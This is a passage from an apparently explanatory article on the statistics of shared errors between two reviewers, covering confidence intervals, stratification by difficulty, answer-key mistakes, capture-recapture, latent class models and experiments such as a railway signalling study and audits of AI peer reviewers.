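The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio also has a simple formula. On the log scale, its margin is 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), where a, b, c and d are the four cell counts. The margin is 0.48 in the example, so the interval runs from 13.3 ÷ e^0.48 to 13.3 × e^0.48. If a cell is empty, the usual fix is to add 0.5 to all four counts.

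The bootstrap is the easiest method for phi and kappa. You draw 1,000 errors at random from the original 1,000, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. You keep A's and B's results on each error together, because resampling them separately would destroy the overlap. You then calculate phi, repeat the process 10,000 times, and report the range of the middle 95% of values. This is the percentile bootstrap, which *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) found to be the most robust method in its comparison. A different version, the basic bootstrap, was almost always the least reliable. Geirhos and colleagues warn against Cohen's original interval for kappa, which later statisticians showed to be wrong but influential papers still use.

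Intervals for kappa tend to be wider than people expect. In simulations by Klein and colleagues with a true kappa of 0.5, they were still about 0.2 wide with 400 items. Klein and colleagues also added intervals to published comparisons of vision models with people. The main finding, that people's errors resemble other people's more than they resemble the models', still held. The overall ranking of the models was fairly stable too, but the intervals of neighbouring models overlapped, so the data could not separate models with similar scores. On one prominent leaderboard, any of the top ten could have ranked second.

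Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 items and an accuracy of around 75%, with a maximum of 90%. Above 90%, there are too few errors to compare, and in small samples the bootstrap values of kappa come out too low. But overlap matters most among good reviewers. Planting harder errors produces more misses and a narrower interval for kappa, though the joint miss rate then no longer applies to ordinary errors.

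All these intervals assume that the items are separate pieces of evidence. If the 1,000 seeded errors are really 50 templates with 20 variants each, and reviewers treat all the variants of a template alike, the experiment effectively contains only 50 errors, and z falls from 12.6 to 2.8. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) notes the same problem with duplicate texts in a classification test. Resampling or shuffling whole templates solves it.

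### Allowing for difficulty

A significant overlap may show only that some errors are harder than others. To find out whether there is more to it, divide the errors into groups of similar difficulty (strata) and compare the reviewers within each group. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 errors are hard:

| | Hard | Easy | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Misses by A | 80 | 20 | 100 |
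| Misses by B | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Joint misses | 44 | 2 | 46 |
| Expected joint misses | 32 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Odds ratio | 2.9 | 4.7 | 13.3 |

If the reviewers failed independently within each group, we would expect 32.5 joint misses, not 10. Unequal difficulty therefore accounts for 22.5 of the 36 extra joint misses and leaves 13.5 unexplained.

The Mantel-Haenszel test checks whether the remaining overlap could be due to chance. It adds up the differences between actual and expected joint misses across the groups, then divides by the square root of the summed hypergeometric variances. The variances are 11.6 and 0.5, so z = 13.5 / √12.1 = 3.9, which is still significant but much less so than the original 12.6. A companion formula combines the groups' odds ratios. It computes two products for each group and divides both by the group's size. The first product is the number of errors both reviewers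 miss times the number both catch. The second is the number only the first reviewer misses times the number only the second misses. The common odds ratio is the sum of the first results across the groups divided by the sum of the second, which here is 3.0.

A shuffle test does the same job with less algebra. It keeps A's misses fixed and randomly reassigns B's misses within each group, 80 among the hard errors and 20 among the easy ones. Repeating this 10,000 times shows how often the number of joint misses reaches 46. Each shuffle preserves both reviewers' miss rates at each level of difficulty and breaks any other link between them. The test also works for measures without a convenient formula, such as the average phi among many reviewers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* used it with three levels of difficulty and got an average phi of 0.060 from the shuffled data, compared with 0.391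 in the real data.

One version of the Mantel-Haenszel test can mislead here. If each error is its own group, and each group's table compares A's result with B's, the test is algebraically the same as McNemar's, as Fagerland and colleagues point out. Statisticians call this a test of "conditional independence" too, but it tests whether the result depends on which reviewer was judging, not whether the two reviewers fail independently.

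### What crude groups leave unexplained

The 13.5 unexplained joint misses might still come from difficulty, because the errors in the hard group needn't be equally hard. Suppose each reviewer misses 65% of one half of that group and 15% of the other half. Each still misses 80 of the 200. Even if they fail independently on every error, they will both miss about 44.5 on average, which is close to the 44 in the table. A significant stratified test therefore shows only that the chosen groups do not explain all the overlap. Nogueira and colleagues separated ordinary tests from edge cases to account for difficulty, but they acknowledge that it may still vary within each category.

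Grouping errors by the reviewers' own results distorts the test for independence. Suppose an error counts as hard if A or B missed it. The example has 154 such errors, and each reviewer missed 100 of them. Independence within this group predicts 65 joint misses, so the actual 46 makes it look as though the reviewers tend to miss different errors. The calculation is circular because the group excludes every error that both reviewers caught.

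Someone other than A and B should therefore rate the difficulty, and the choice of rater affects the result. Suppose A and B are AI models, and people find an error easy but most models miss it. If people rate the difficulty, the error will go in the easy group, and the models' shared blind spot will show up as unexplained overlap. If other AI models do the rating, the error will go in the hard group, and the overlap will look like an effect of difficulty. Both analyses are legitimate, but they answer different questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured difficulty by disagreement among people, so its shuffle test doesn't rule out overlap caused by errors that are hard specifically for language models.

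Grouping items by difficulty can also leave other causes of shared errors in place. If two people judge the items in the same order and both get tired, they will tend to miss the same errors near the end. Geirhos and colleagues recommend shuffling the order separately for each person.

None of these adjustments changes the pair's joint miss rate, which is 4.6% whether difficulty explains all of the overlap or none of it. Someone deciding whether to rely on the pair needs that rate. The stratified figure is for people trying to improve the pair.

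### Showing that the overlap is small enough

A non-significant result is weak evidence of independence. Suppose a team plants only 100 errors, and A and B each miss ten, including two that they both miss. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 26%, but the 95% interval for the joint miss rate runs from 0.2% to 7%, which includes both the 1% that independence predicts and the 4.6% of the correlated pair. The team would need to plant roughly 700 errors to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the joint miss rate from 1% to 2%.

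It is better to set a maximum tolerable joint miss rate in advance and test whether the true rate is below it. If the limit is 2% and there are 1,000 seeded errors, the pair passes with no more than 12 joint misses, because a pair with a true rate of 2% has less than a 5% chance of doing that well. Two independent reviewers who each miss 10% of errors would pass about four times in five. Using too few seeded errors makes this test harder to pass, unlike a test of independence, which becomes easier.

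If the two reviewers jointly miss none of 300 seeded errors, the upper 95% bound on their joint miss rate is still about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of errors gives this approximation. The exact bound is 0.99%, the rate at which there would be a 5% chance of no joint misses in 300 errors. The bootstrap doesn't work here, because every resample of a batch with no joint misses also has none, so the interval runs from zero to zero.

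The bound falls slowly as the experiment grows. To show that a pair lets only one error in 10,000 through, as independent reviewers with 1% miss rates would, a team would have to plant about 30,000 errors and see no joint misses. With very reliable reviewers, a team can therefore hardly ever confirm that a pair is good by counting joint misses, though the count can still reveal a bad pair.

Choosing the best of many pairs makes the problem worse. Nine reviewers form 36 pairs. If every pair has a true joint miss rate of 4.6% and the team plants 100 errors, about two of the 36 will by chance have one joint miss or none, as independent reviewers with 10% miss rates typically would. A team that picks the pair with the least overlap should test it again on new errors.

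### Errors in the answer key

All of these methods depend on a correct answer key. If the key contains a wrong answer, two reviewers who correctly reject it will both be marked wrong, and their agreement will look like a joint failure.

A few mistakes in the key can produce convincing but false evidence that two reviewers don't fail independently. Suppose A and B each misjudge 10% of items, independently of each other, and 20 of the 1,000 seeded errors (2%) are not really errors. Both reviewers miss an average of 9.8 of the 980 real errors. On the other 20, both correctly find nothing wrong 81% of the time, which adds an average of 16.2 apparent joint misses, for a total of 26.

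Each reviewer's recorded miss rate also rises, from 10% to 11.6%. If those misses were independent, we would expect 13.5 joint misses, but the recorded number is almost twice that. The z-score is 3.9 and phi is 0.12, even though the reviewers have no tendency to fail together.

The distortion is far worse for good reviewers. If two reviewers each misjudge 1% of items independently and 2% of the key is wrong, the recorded joint miss rate is 1.97%, while the true rate is 0.01%. Nearly every apparent joint miss comes from a mistake in the key, and the recorded phi is about 0.65.

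Even a deliberately seeded error may not be a real error. Nogueira and colleagues checked their test suites by making small changes to correct programs and measuring how many the tests detected. The tests detected 86.1% of the changes, but some of the undetected ones had no effect on what the program did. If you counted those as seeded errors, you would record a joint miss for each one, however good the reviewers were.

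Joint failures are few enough to check by hand. In the 10% example, someone would recheck 26 items and find that about 16 were mistakes in the key. The checker shouldn't know which items the reviewers failed on, so it helps to mix in some that they got right. Rechecking those also catches some cases of the opposite problem, where the key contains the same mistake as both reviewers and marks a real joint failure as two correct answers. This is most likely when the key comes from people or models similar to the reviewers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* avoided one newer benchmark because AI models from the same families as its judges had supplied some of the answers.

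## What can be learned about shared errors when nobody knows the right answers?

Without an answer key, two reviewers' verdicts show how often they agree, but not how often they are both wrong. Suppose A and B say yes or no to every item and agree on 82% of them. If each is right 90% of the time and they fail independently, then

agreement = both right + both wrong = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

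But two much worse reviewers could agree just as often. Suppose each is right only 70% of the time and the phi between their failures is 0.57. Both are then wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.57 × 0.21 = 21% of items, compared with 1% for the good pair. Each is wrong alone on another 9%, so they disagree on 18% and agree on 82%.

Looking at the verdicts in more detail may not help. If half the items contain an error and both kinds of mistake are equally common, the two reviewers in each pair both flag 41% of items and both pass another 41%. Kappa, calculated from the verdicts themselves, is 0.64 for both pairs.

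Disagreement sets a lower limit on the error rates. Exactly one reviewer is wrong on each item they disagree about, so the two error rates add up to the 18% disagreement rate plus twice the joint failure rate. The reviewers' average accuracy therefore can't be higher than 91%, but it could be far lower.

To learn more from the verdicts, you have to make assumptions. Two families of methods do this, but the basic version of each assumes that the reviewers fail independently, which is what we want to test.

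### Estimating how many errors both reviewers missed

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them, releasing them and then catching a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a fifth of the population. Software engineers have used this method, capture-recapture, in inspections since 1992, according to Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Faults take the place of animals, and each reviewer's list of faults is a catch. If the reviewers find n1 and n2 faults, with m in common, then

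estimated total = n1 × n2 / m

The formula works because m / n2 is the share of the faults found by B that A also found. If the reviewers are independent, this share should be about the same as A's catch rate for all faults. The table shows what happens when the reviewers are not independent. Each program has 100 faults, and each reviewer finds 60.

| | Independent reviewers | Overlapping reviewers |
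|---|---|---|
| Faults found by both | 36 | 48 |
| Faults found by at least one | 84 | 72 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 75 |
| Faults that seem to remain | 16 | 3 |
| Faults that actually remain | 16 | 28 |

The overlapping reviewers, whose phi is 0.5, found fewer faults but seem to have found almost all of them, because the formula gives a low estimate of the faults left when the overlap is large.

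The true number of remaining faults is the estimated number multiplied by the odds ratio, which is 9.3 here. The estimate is the number only A found times the number only B found, divided by the number both found: 12 × 12 / 48 = 3. A team that had measured the odds ratio with seeded errors could correct the estimate, but only if the reviewers' findings overlapped to the same degree on seeded errors as on natural ones.

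Capture-recapture can estimate the total number of errors accurately and still be far off on how many both reviewers missed. In the earlier example, each reviewer misses 2% of easy errors and 18% of hard ones. If there are 1,000 errors, half of them hard, capture-recapture estimates a total of 992, which is less than 1% too low. But it estimates that both reviewers missed about 9 errors, when they actually missed about 16.

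False alarms, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If each reviewer flags different things that are not faults, n1 and n2 rise but m does not. Someone therefore has to confirm that every item on each list is a real fault.

### How well the method worked in software inspections

El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated inspections of a document with 30 faults, running 1,000 inspections for each of 48 combinations of inspectors and faults. They recommend Chapman's estimator, which estimates the total number of faults as (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1, where n1 and n2 are the numbers of faults each inspector found and m is the number both found. It still gives an answer when the inspectors found none of the same faults, whereas the simple formula, n1 × n2 / m, would divide by zero.

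When both inspectors had a 72% chance of finding each fault, the median estimate was exactly right. El-Emam and Laitenberger then made 20 of the 30 faults hard, giving each inspector only an 8% chance of finding each one. The median estimate fell to 14. The two inspectors found about 12 faults between them on average, so about 2 seemed to remain when there were really 18. With a smaller difference in difficulty (chances of 32% and 48%), the median estimate was only 10% too low.

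El-Emam and Laitenberger argue that the estimate only has to be good enough to decide whether to inspect the document again. Suppose a company wants inspections to find at least 57% of faults, which was the average in a review of published studies. If inspectors find 20 of 30 faults and the estimated total is 24, they seem to have found 83% instead of 67%, but both figures are above 57%, so passing the document is still the right decision. Overall, Chapman's estimator led to better decisions than never reinspecting, which was the usual practice. But it can fail badly when there are many faults that are hard to find. If inspectors find 12 faults and the estimated total is 14, they seem to have found 86%, so the company would pass the document even though they had found only about 40%.

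Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) found the same bias in data from real inspections of requirements documents. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, they report that the estimates were generally too low and were particularly inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors, a range that includes pairs.

Even a large number of inspectors doesn't guarantee a good estimate. In a Swedish experiment, 27 students inspected taxi management software with 37 known faults. Together they found 33 and missed four. Alpizar-Jara, Infante and Martins, in *Inspecções de software usando modelos de captura-recaptura na estimação de falhas*, reanalysed the data in several ways and got estimates ranging from 23 to 47. Using only the first 13 students gave an estimate of 23, with a 95% interval from 23 to 30. When they sorted the students by how many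 faults each had found, one model gave an estimate of 33 and an interval from 33 to 33, which wrongly ruled out any remaining faults.

That model allows a fault to become easier or harder to find after someone has found it. Finding a fault doesn't change it, but inspectors may tell one another about it, so Alpizar-Jara and colleagues suggest that a good fit could mean the inspectors weren't independent. But the result depends on the order of the inspectors, and Briand and colleagues had rejected such models because inspectors have no natural order.

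### Attempts to correct the estimate

The most popular correction is the jackknife estimator, which allows some faults to be harder to find than others. It assumes that if many faults were found by only one inspector, many others were probably found by none. With two inspectors, its simplest form is the number of different faults they found plus half the number that only one of them found. For the overlapping pair in the table, this gives 72 + 24 / 2 = 84, which is closer to the true total of 100 than the original estimate of 75. But it gives 108 for the independent pair, whose original estimate was correct.

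Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife, as do most of the evaluations that Ahrefors and colleagues reviewed. However, it helps little when there are only two reviewers. In El-Emam and Laitenberger's simulation with 20 hard faults, the jackknife's median estimate was also 14.

Another option is to scale up the estimate using experience from earlier inspections. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam (1995), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, found that a method using such an experience factor improved the estimates. Briand and colleagues also tried to calibrate their estimates on past errors, but found limits to this approach, first in theory and then in their data. A correction learned on one document should work on another only if the inspectors' misses overlap to a similar degree on both.

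Chun (2006), in *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model*, addressed the assumption of independence with a method based on the correlations between inspectors. In a numerical analysis, the method outperformed the traditional models. But two inspectors alone don't provide enough information for such a correction. Their lists yield three counts: faults found by both, by A alone and by B alone. If the inspectors are independent, there are three unknowns to estimate, the total number of faults and the two catch rates. A correlation would be a fourth unknown, so its value has to come from another source.

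A team could also ask inspectors to estimate what percentage of the faults they found. In El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich (1999), *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*, 30 professional engineers did this after inspecting code. The median error in the resulting estimates of total faults was zero, and using them led to better decisions than never reinspecting. Individual engineers may still have been inaccurate, but their guesses had no general tendency to be too low, unlike most capture-recapture estimates.

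### Estimating error rates from verdicts alone

Latent class models treat the true state of each item as hidden, or "latent", and use the verdicts to estimate each reviewer's miss rate and false-alarm rate, as well as the share of items that contain an error. A well-known early example is in Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979).

Their method starts with a guess at the probability that each item contains an error, such as the share of reviewers who flagged it. It uses these probabilities to calculate each reviewer's miss and false-alarm rates, uses those rates to recalculate the probabilities, and repeats both steps until the numbers barely change. To combine several verdicts on one item, it multiplies the probabilities of the individual verdicts. This is correct only if the reviewers' verdicts are conditionally independent,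 both among items with errors and among items without them. Eckhardt and Lee's argument implies that this independence fails whenever some errors are harder than others for all the reviewers to catch.

Such a method can work only if the verdicts provide at least as many independent pieces of information as there are unknowns. Two reviewers can produce four patterns of verdicts on an item: both flag it, only A does, only B does, or neither does. The four proportions add up to 100%, so they provide only three independent pieces of information. There are five unknowns: each reviewer's miss rate and false-alarm rate, and the share of items with errors.

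| Design | Independent proportions | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers, one batch | 3 | 5 |
| Two reviewers, two batches | 6 | 6 |
| Three reviewers, one batch | 7 | 7 |
| Four reviewers, one batch | 15 | 9 |

*Comparative diagnostic evaluation of real-time PCR and culture for detecting pathogens* applied a latent class model to two tests for infected wounds, but two tests gave too few proportions to determine the error rates. Many different sets of error rates fitted the data equally well, and the answer depended on the starting guess, so the researchers discarded it and added a third test.

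Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that the error rates of two tests can be estimated by using both tests on two populations with different rates of disease. For two reviewers, a second batch adds three proportions but only one unknown, its own share of errors. The two batches together give six proportions and six unknowns, which is enough to estimate everything if the assumptions hold, but leaves no spare data to test those assumptions, including independence.

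### A perfect fit to the wrong answer

Suppose A and B each miss 20% of errors and wrongly flag 10% of sound items. Their false alarms are independent, but their misses have a phi of 0.4. They review one batch in which 20% of items contain errors and another in which 50% do. The table compares the true values with the estimates Hui and Walter's method would give with unlimited data.

| | True value | Estimate |
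|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer's miss rate | 20% | 10.9% |
| Each reviewer's false-alarm rate | 10% | 10% |
| Joint miss rate | 10.4% | 1.2% |
| Items with errors, first batch | 20% | 17.7% |
| Items with errors, second batch | 50% | 44.2% |
| Items both flag, first batch | 14.9% | 14.9% |
| Items both flag, second batch | 35.7% | 35.7% |

The method makes the reviewers look almost twice as good as they are and estimates their joint miss rate at about one-ninth of its true value. The wrong values reproduce all six proportions exactly, so checking the model's fit could not reveal the problem.

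Adding more batches doesn't make it possible to estimate the correlation between the misses, even though three batches give nine proportions and there are only seven other unknowns. The true values and the wrong ones also predict the same verdicts for a third batch, whatever its share of errors. If 80% of its items contain errors, the wrong values fit perfectly with a share of 70.8%. Extra batches can show that the reviewers' accuracy varies from batch to batch, but not that their misses overlap.

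Having as many proportions as unknowns is therefore necessary but not sufficient. A model is *identifiable* only if different values of the unknowns always predict different data. Jones, Johnson and colleagues (2010) write in *Identifiability of Models for Multiple Diagnostic Testing* that people commonly believe counting proportions and unknowns is enough, although Goodman showed in 1974 that it is not.

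*Use of latent class models to accommodate inter-laboratory variation* points out that even the standard models usually have two solutions that fit equally well. Swapping the labels "error" and "no error" turns a reviewer who catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound items into one who catches 5% and wrongly flags 90%. You can easily tell which solution is right if you know that the reviewers are better than chance.

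Hui and Walter's method also assumes that each reviewer has the same miss and false-alarm rates in both batches. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, stress that a test's accuracy depends on the population. If accuracy differs between two groups, a single shared estimate will be too high for one and too low for the other, as *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* warns about vaccinated and unvaccinated cattle.

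Suitable batches can be hard to find. Lewis and Torgerson note that the method can perform very poorly when the batches have similar shares of errors, so the shares need to differ clearly. But whatever makes one batch worse may also change how hard its errors are to catch. A team could compare reports by trainees with reports by experts, for example, but the trainees' mistakes would probably be more obvious. *Evaluation of the accuracy of the IDvet serological test for Mycoplasma bovis* divided New Zealand's cattle by island. Infections spread mainly through livestock movements, which mostly stay within an island, so the two islands' cattle could have different infection rates for reasons unrelated to the tests.

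### How shared mistakes make reviewers look accurate

A third reviewer makes it possible to estimate accuracy from a single batch, but the result can be badly wrong if two of the three share mistakes. Suppose each reviewer is equally accurate on items with and without errors. For any two reviewers, define r as twice their agreement rate minus 1. If A and B are right with probabilities a and b and fail independently, then r = (2a − 1)(2b − 1). Three reviewers form three pairs, and combining their equations gives

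(2a − 1)² = r(A, B) × r(A, C) / r(B, C)

If all three are right 80% of the time and fail independently, each pair agrees on 68% of items, so every r is 0.36. The formula then gives the correct accuracy of 80%. If A's and B's failures instead have a phi of 0.5, they agree with each other on 84% of items, which raises their r to 0.68, while their agreement with C stays the same. A and B now appear to be 91% accurate and C only 72%, although all three are still right 80% of the time. A team that chose reviewers by these scores would drop C, the only one whose failures are independent of the others'. If half the items contain errors, the wrong accuracies again fit the data perfectly.

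*Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives the general formulas for three tests and concludes that they "clearly have no basis" if conditional independence fails. It recommends justifying any assumption about dependence with biological knowledge of how the tests produce their results.

With four reviewers, there are six more proportions than unknowns, so the model's fit can be checked. To examine how well such checks work, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated 504,000 sets of results from four tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. They analysed the results with a model that assumed independence. The model typically overstated the share of patients each of these two tests caught, by a median of 9.4 percentage points. Its 95%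 intervals for these two shares contained the true value only about 18% of the time. With 5,000 patients, the largest sample, this fell to about 5%, because more data made the intervals narrower without moving them closer to the truth.

The usual checks detected a problem in about 65% to 74% of cases, but they usually pointed to the wrong tests. One common check compares the observed correlation between each pair of tests with the correlation the model predicts. It correctly identified the dependent pair 12.1% of the time and picked the other two tests instead 64.9% of the time.

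One simulated setting shows why. All four tests were 90% accurate, and the dependent pair agreed on 87% of patients, compared with 82% for every other pair. The model overestimated the accuracy of the dependent tests, which raised their predicted agreement to 86%. To do this, it had to underestimate the accuracy of the other two tests, and it predicted that they would agree on only 79% of patients instead of 82%. The mismatch therefore appeared between two tests that had no dependence. The check worked properly when the other two tests were much more accurate than the dependent pair.

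You can add correlations to the model. Four reviewers form six pairs, and each pair may share misses, false alarms or both, which makes twelve possible correlations. There are only six spare proportions to estimate them from, so someone has to decide in advance which correlations to include.

A model can estimate error rates well without known answers if it allows for correlated errors between the right tests. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated four similar blood tests alongside a laboratory culture that worked differently. When the blood tests tended to miss the same infected patients, a model that assumed independence overestimated the culture's false-alarm rate, and its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 8.3% of the time. Allowing the blood tests' misses to be correlated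 raised this to 96.9%. Allowing for that correlation when there was none barely reduced precision, so Keddie and colleagues recommend including it even when researchers are unsure that it exists.

The choice also affects estimates from real data. Keddie and colleagues reanalysed results from 320 patients in Thailand who had been tested for melioidosis, a bacterial infection. One blood test's estimated false-alarm rate was 24% if all the tests were independent, 38% if the blood tests shared false alarms, and 35% if they shared both misses and false alarms. The last model fitted the data best, but the other two models that allowed correlations among all the blood tests fitted nearly as well.

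Even a flawed latent class model may be better than treating one reviewer as infallible. Assuming that a senior doctor is always right, a temptation Walter and Irwig mention, biases the estimates of everyone else's errors. In Keddie and colleagues' simulations, treating the culture test as perfect did much more damage than wrongly assuming independence.

No model can detect an error that every reviewer is certain to miss, however many reviewers there are. If all the reviewers treat such errors exactly like sound items, their verdicts are the same as if those errors did not exist.

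### Checking items on which the reviewers agree

The practical solution is to find the true answers for a random sample of items, including ones on which the reviewers agree. Checking only the flagged items would not reveal errors that both reviewers missed. Walter, in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited*, notes that doctors usually confirm a diagnosis only in people with at least one positive result, which leaves out anyone whose disease every test missed.

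Checking a fairly small random sample of items can show whether the estimates are right, which extra batches cannot do. In the two-batch example, A and B both pass about 67% of items in the first batch. Of those items, 3.1% contain an error, but the wrong estimates imply only 0.3%. A team that checks 300 of these passed items at random should find about nine errors, compared with one if the estimates were right.

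The team can estimate the number of joint misses by multiplying the number of items both reviewers passed by the share of the sample that contained errors. It should also check the items that only one reviewer flagged, to learn how many of A's misses B caught. Checking a sample of the items both flagged reveals their joint false alarms. The team can check a larger share of some groups than of others, as long as it chooses items at random within each group and scales up each group's result separately.

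Teams with better reviewers need to check larger samples. Suppose the correlated pair from the first table reviews 10,000 items, of which 1,000 contain errors, and raises no false alarms. Both reviewers pass 9,046 items, including 46 with errors. Capture-recapture would estimate about three joint misses. If a team checked 500 of the passed items and found no errors, all the passed items together could still contain about 54, so the result wouldn't rule out 46. A sample of 2,000 would contain about ten errors. The estimate would then be 45 joint misses, with a 95% interval from about 22 to 83, and the added catch rate would be between 39% and 71%. That estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to show that the reviewers are not independent.

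The true answers shouldn't come from people or models similar to the reviewers. It is safer to use a different kind of evidence, such as running the program, repeating a measurement with a better instrument or waiting to see what happens, as the Norwegian breast-screening study did.

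## How do you design an experiment that finds the cause of shared errors?

To find out why two reviewers miss the same errors, you change one possible cause, keep everything else the same, and see whether they miss fewer errors in common. Counting the shared errors is not enough, because different causes can produce the same count.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three AI models' forecasts on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architectures as possible causes. But the three models may share all of these, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Some of the correlation may also come from surprising outcomes. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for every model, so a surprising outcome pushes all three errors in the same direction.

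*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of AI judge made the same grading errors, but it could not determine the cause from its data. The possible causes it lists include overly literal reading, similar training and disagreement among the human raters.

### What each explanation predicts

The table lists four possible causes of joint misses. Each would make a different group of reviewers fail together, and a different change would help with each.

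| Cause | Who misses the same errors | What should reduce the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Hard errors | Reviewers of every kind | Comparing errors of equal difficulty |
| Shared blind spot | Reviewers with the same training, method or information | Changing that feature in one reviewer |
| Influence | Reviewers who know each other's verdicts | Blind review |
| Faulty answer key | Above all, the most accurate reviewers | Correcting the key |

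Two reviewers may miss the same error because it is hard to catch or because they share a blind spot. To tell which, you need reviewers who lack the feature you suspect of causing the blind spot. If two AI models miss an error that most people catch, the models probably share a blind spot. If people with different training and tools miss it too, difficulty is the better explanation.

Influence is easier to test. You let B see A's verdict on a random half of the items and hide it on the other half. If the joint miss rate is 7% when B can see the verdict and 4.6% when B can't, influence adds 2.4 percentage points, and the remaining 4.6 must have another explanation.

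A faulty answer key is different because the reviewers are right but are scored as wrong. Blind review won't reduce the overlap, and neither will more capable reviewers, because they will reject the key's wrong answer more consistently.

Shared errors may have several causes at once, so it is better to estimate how much each contributes than to look for a single cause.

### The railway signalling experiment

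Littlewood and colleagues analysed an experiment that tested whether people who use different methods miss different faults. Visits to railway signalling contractors had suggested that people who read the code and people who test the program tend to find different faults. But the contractors differed in the complexity of their work and the expertise of their staff, and they did not keep the two methods separate.

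Psychologists therefore moved the comparison to a laboratory. They recruited 88 computer science students, taught them the principles of signalling, and then trained half to check code and half to run tests. Each student examined two simulated programs, each seeded with eight faults taken from those seen during the visits. Either method could in principle find every fault. The researchers excluded some students, which left 27 checkers and 36 testers.

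These are the miss rates for Program 2. The last column multiplies the other two.

| Fault | Missed by checkers | Missed by testers | Missed by one of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 8.3% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 81.5% | 27.8% | 22.6% |
| 3 | 59.3% | 50.0% | 29.6% |
| 4 | 14.8% | 94.4% | 14.0% |
| 5 | 44.4% | 27.8% | 12.3% |
| 6 | 29.6% | 77.8% | 23.0% |
| 7 | 22.2% | 80.6% | 17.9% |
| 8 | 77.8% | 27.8% | 21.6% |
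| Average | 44.0% | 49.3% | 17.9% |

Each miss rate estimates the difficulty function, the probability that a reviewer of that kind misses that fault. A checker and a tester would both miss 17.9% of the faults, the average of the last column. Two checkers would both miss 25.3%, the average of the squared rates in the checkers' column. If a checker and a tester failed independently over all eight faults, they would both miss 0.440 × 0.493 = 21.7%, the product of their average miss rates.

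The next table gives the share of faults that each kind of pair would miss in each program and, in brackets, the share expected if the pair's two members failed independently.

| Pair | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkers | 23.5% (17.0%) | 25.3% (19.3%) |
| Two testers | 28.2% (22.3%) | 32.9% (24.3%) |
| One of each | 19.9% (19.4%) | 17.9% (21.7%) |

Testers missed more faults than checkers in both programs, but a tester was still a better partner for a checker than a second checker was. In Program 2, a second checker would catch 42% of the first one's misses, and a tester would catch 59%. The mixed pair does better there than independence predicts, because checkers easily found several of the faults that testers usually missed, and vice versa. In Program 1, the mixed pair does slightly worse than independence predicts, but it still leaves fewer faults than two checkers or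 two testers.

The type of fault explains much of this. Signalling engineers translate the train directions permitted on a track plan into labels that a computer can read, and four of the 16 faults involved these labels. Checkers missed these four faults 70% of the time and testers 29%. For the other twelve, the miss rates were 33% for checkers and 55% for testers. Within each group of faults, those that were hard for checkers were no more or less likely than the rest to be hard for testers.

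Littlewood and colleagues suggest using these group averages to choose reviewers for a new program. They calculate that if half its faults involved labels, two testers would miss 19.2% of the faults and a mixed pair 19.4%, a slight advantage for two testers. But they also point out that group averages overstate how well pairs of the same kind perform, because the averages ignore differences in difficulty within a group. Weighting the 16 faults individually instead gives 23.4% for two testers and 19.5% for a mixed pair, so the mixed pair would be the better choice.

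The experiment is a good model, but it is small. The correlation between the checkers' and testers' miss rates is −0.53 in Program 2 and 0.06 in Program 1. With eight faults, a correlation at least as strong as −0.53 would occur by chance almost one time in five. Over all 16 faults, the correlation is −0.25, which could also easily occur by chance. The exclusions are another concern because they removed about 17 of the 44 checkers but only eight of the 44 testers.

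The experiment also didn't observe any pairs at work. Multiplying the two rates for each fault assumes that a checker and a tester don't influence each other and aren't both distracted at the same time. The figures show what their different methods would contribute if nothing else linked their misses.

### Planting errors of several types

Suppose a journal uses two AI models to look for errors in research papers and wants to know why they miss the same ones. It should plant errors of several types, because a shared blind spot will show up as a type of error that both models miss unusually often.

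In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) used a design the journal could copy. They planted 357 errors in 30 papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors were of four types (mathematics, numbers, citations and general problems) and three levels of severity. A subtle citation error might slightly misquote a value from another paper, while a blatant one would reverse the cited paper's conclusion.

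They made three altered copies of each paper. Each copy contained one error of each type, and the severities rotated so that every combination of type and severity appeared once across the three copies. Spreading the errors over three copies made each copy more like a real paper. A fourth, unaltered copy measured false alarms. With 35 papers, the journal would get 420 errors, 105 of each type. An AI model can review all four copies in separate sessions, but a person should see only one copy of each paper, because comparing two would reveal the errors.

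For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to language models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. The eleven systems in his results all missed the other seven, whereas the expected number would have been about 0.02 if they had failed independently.

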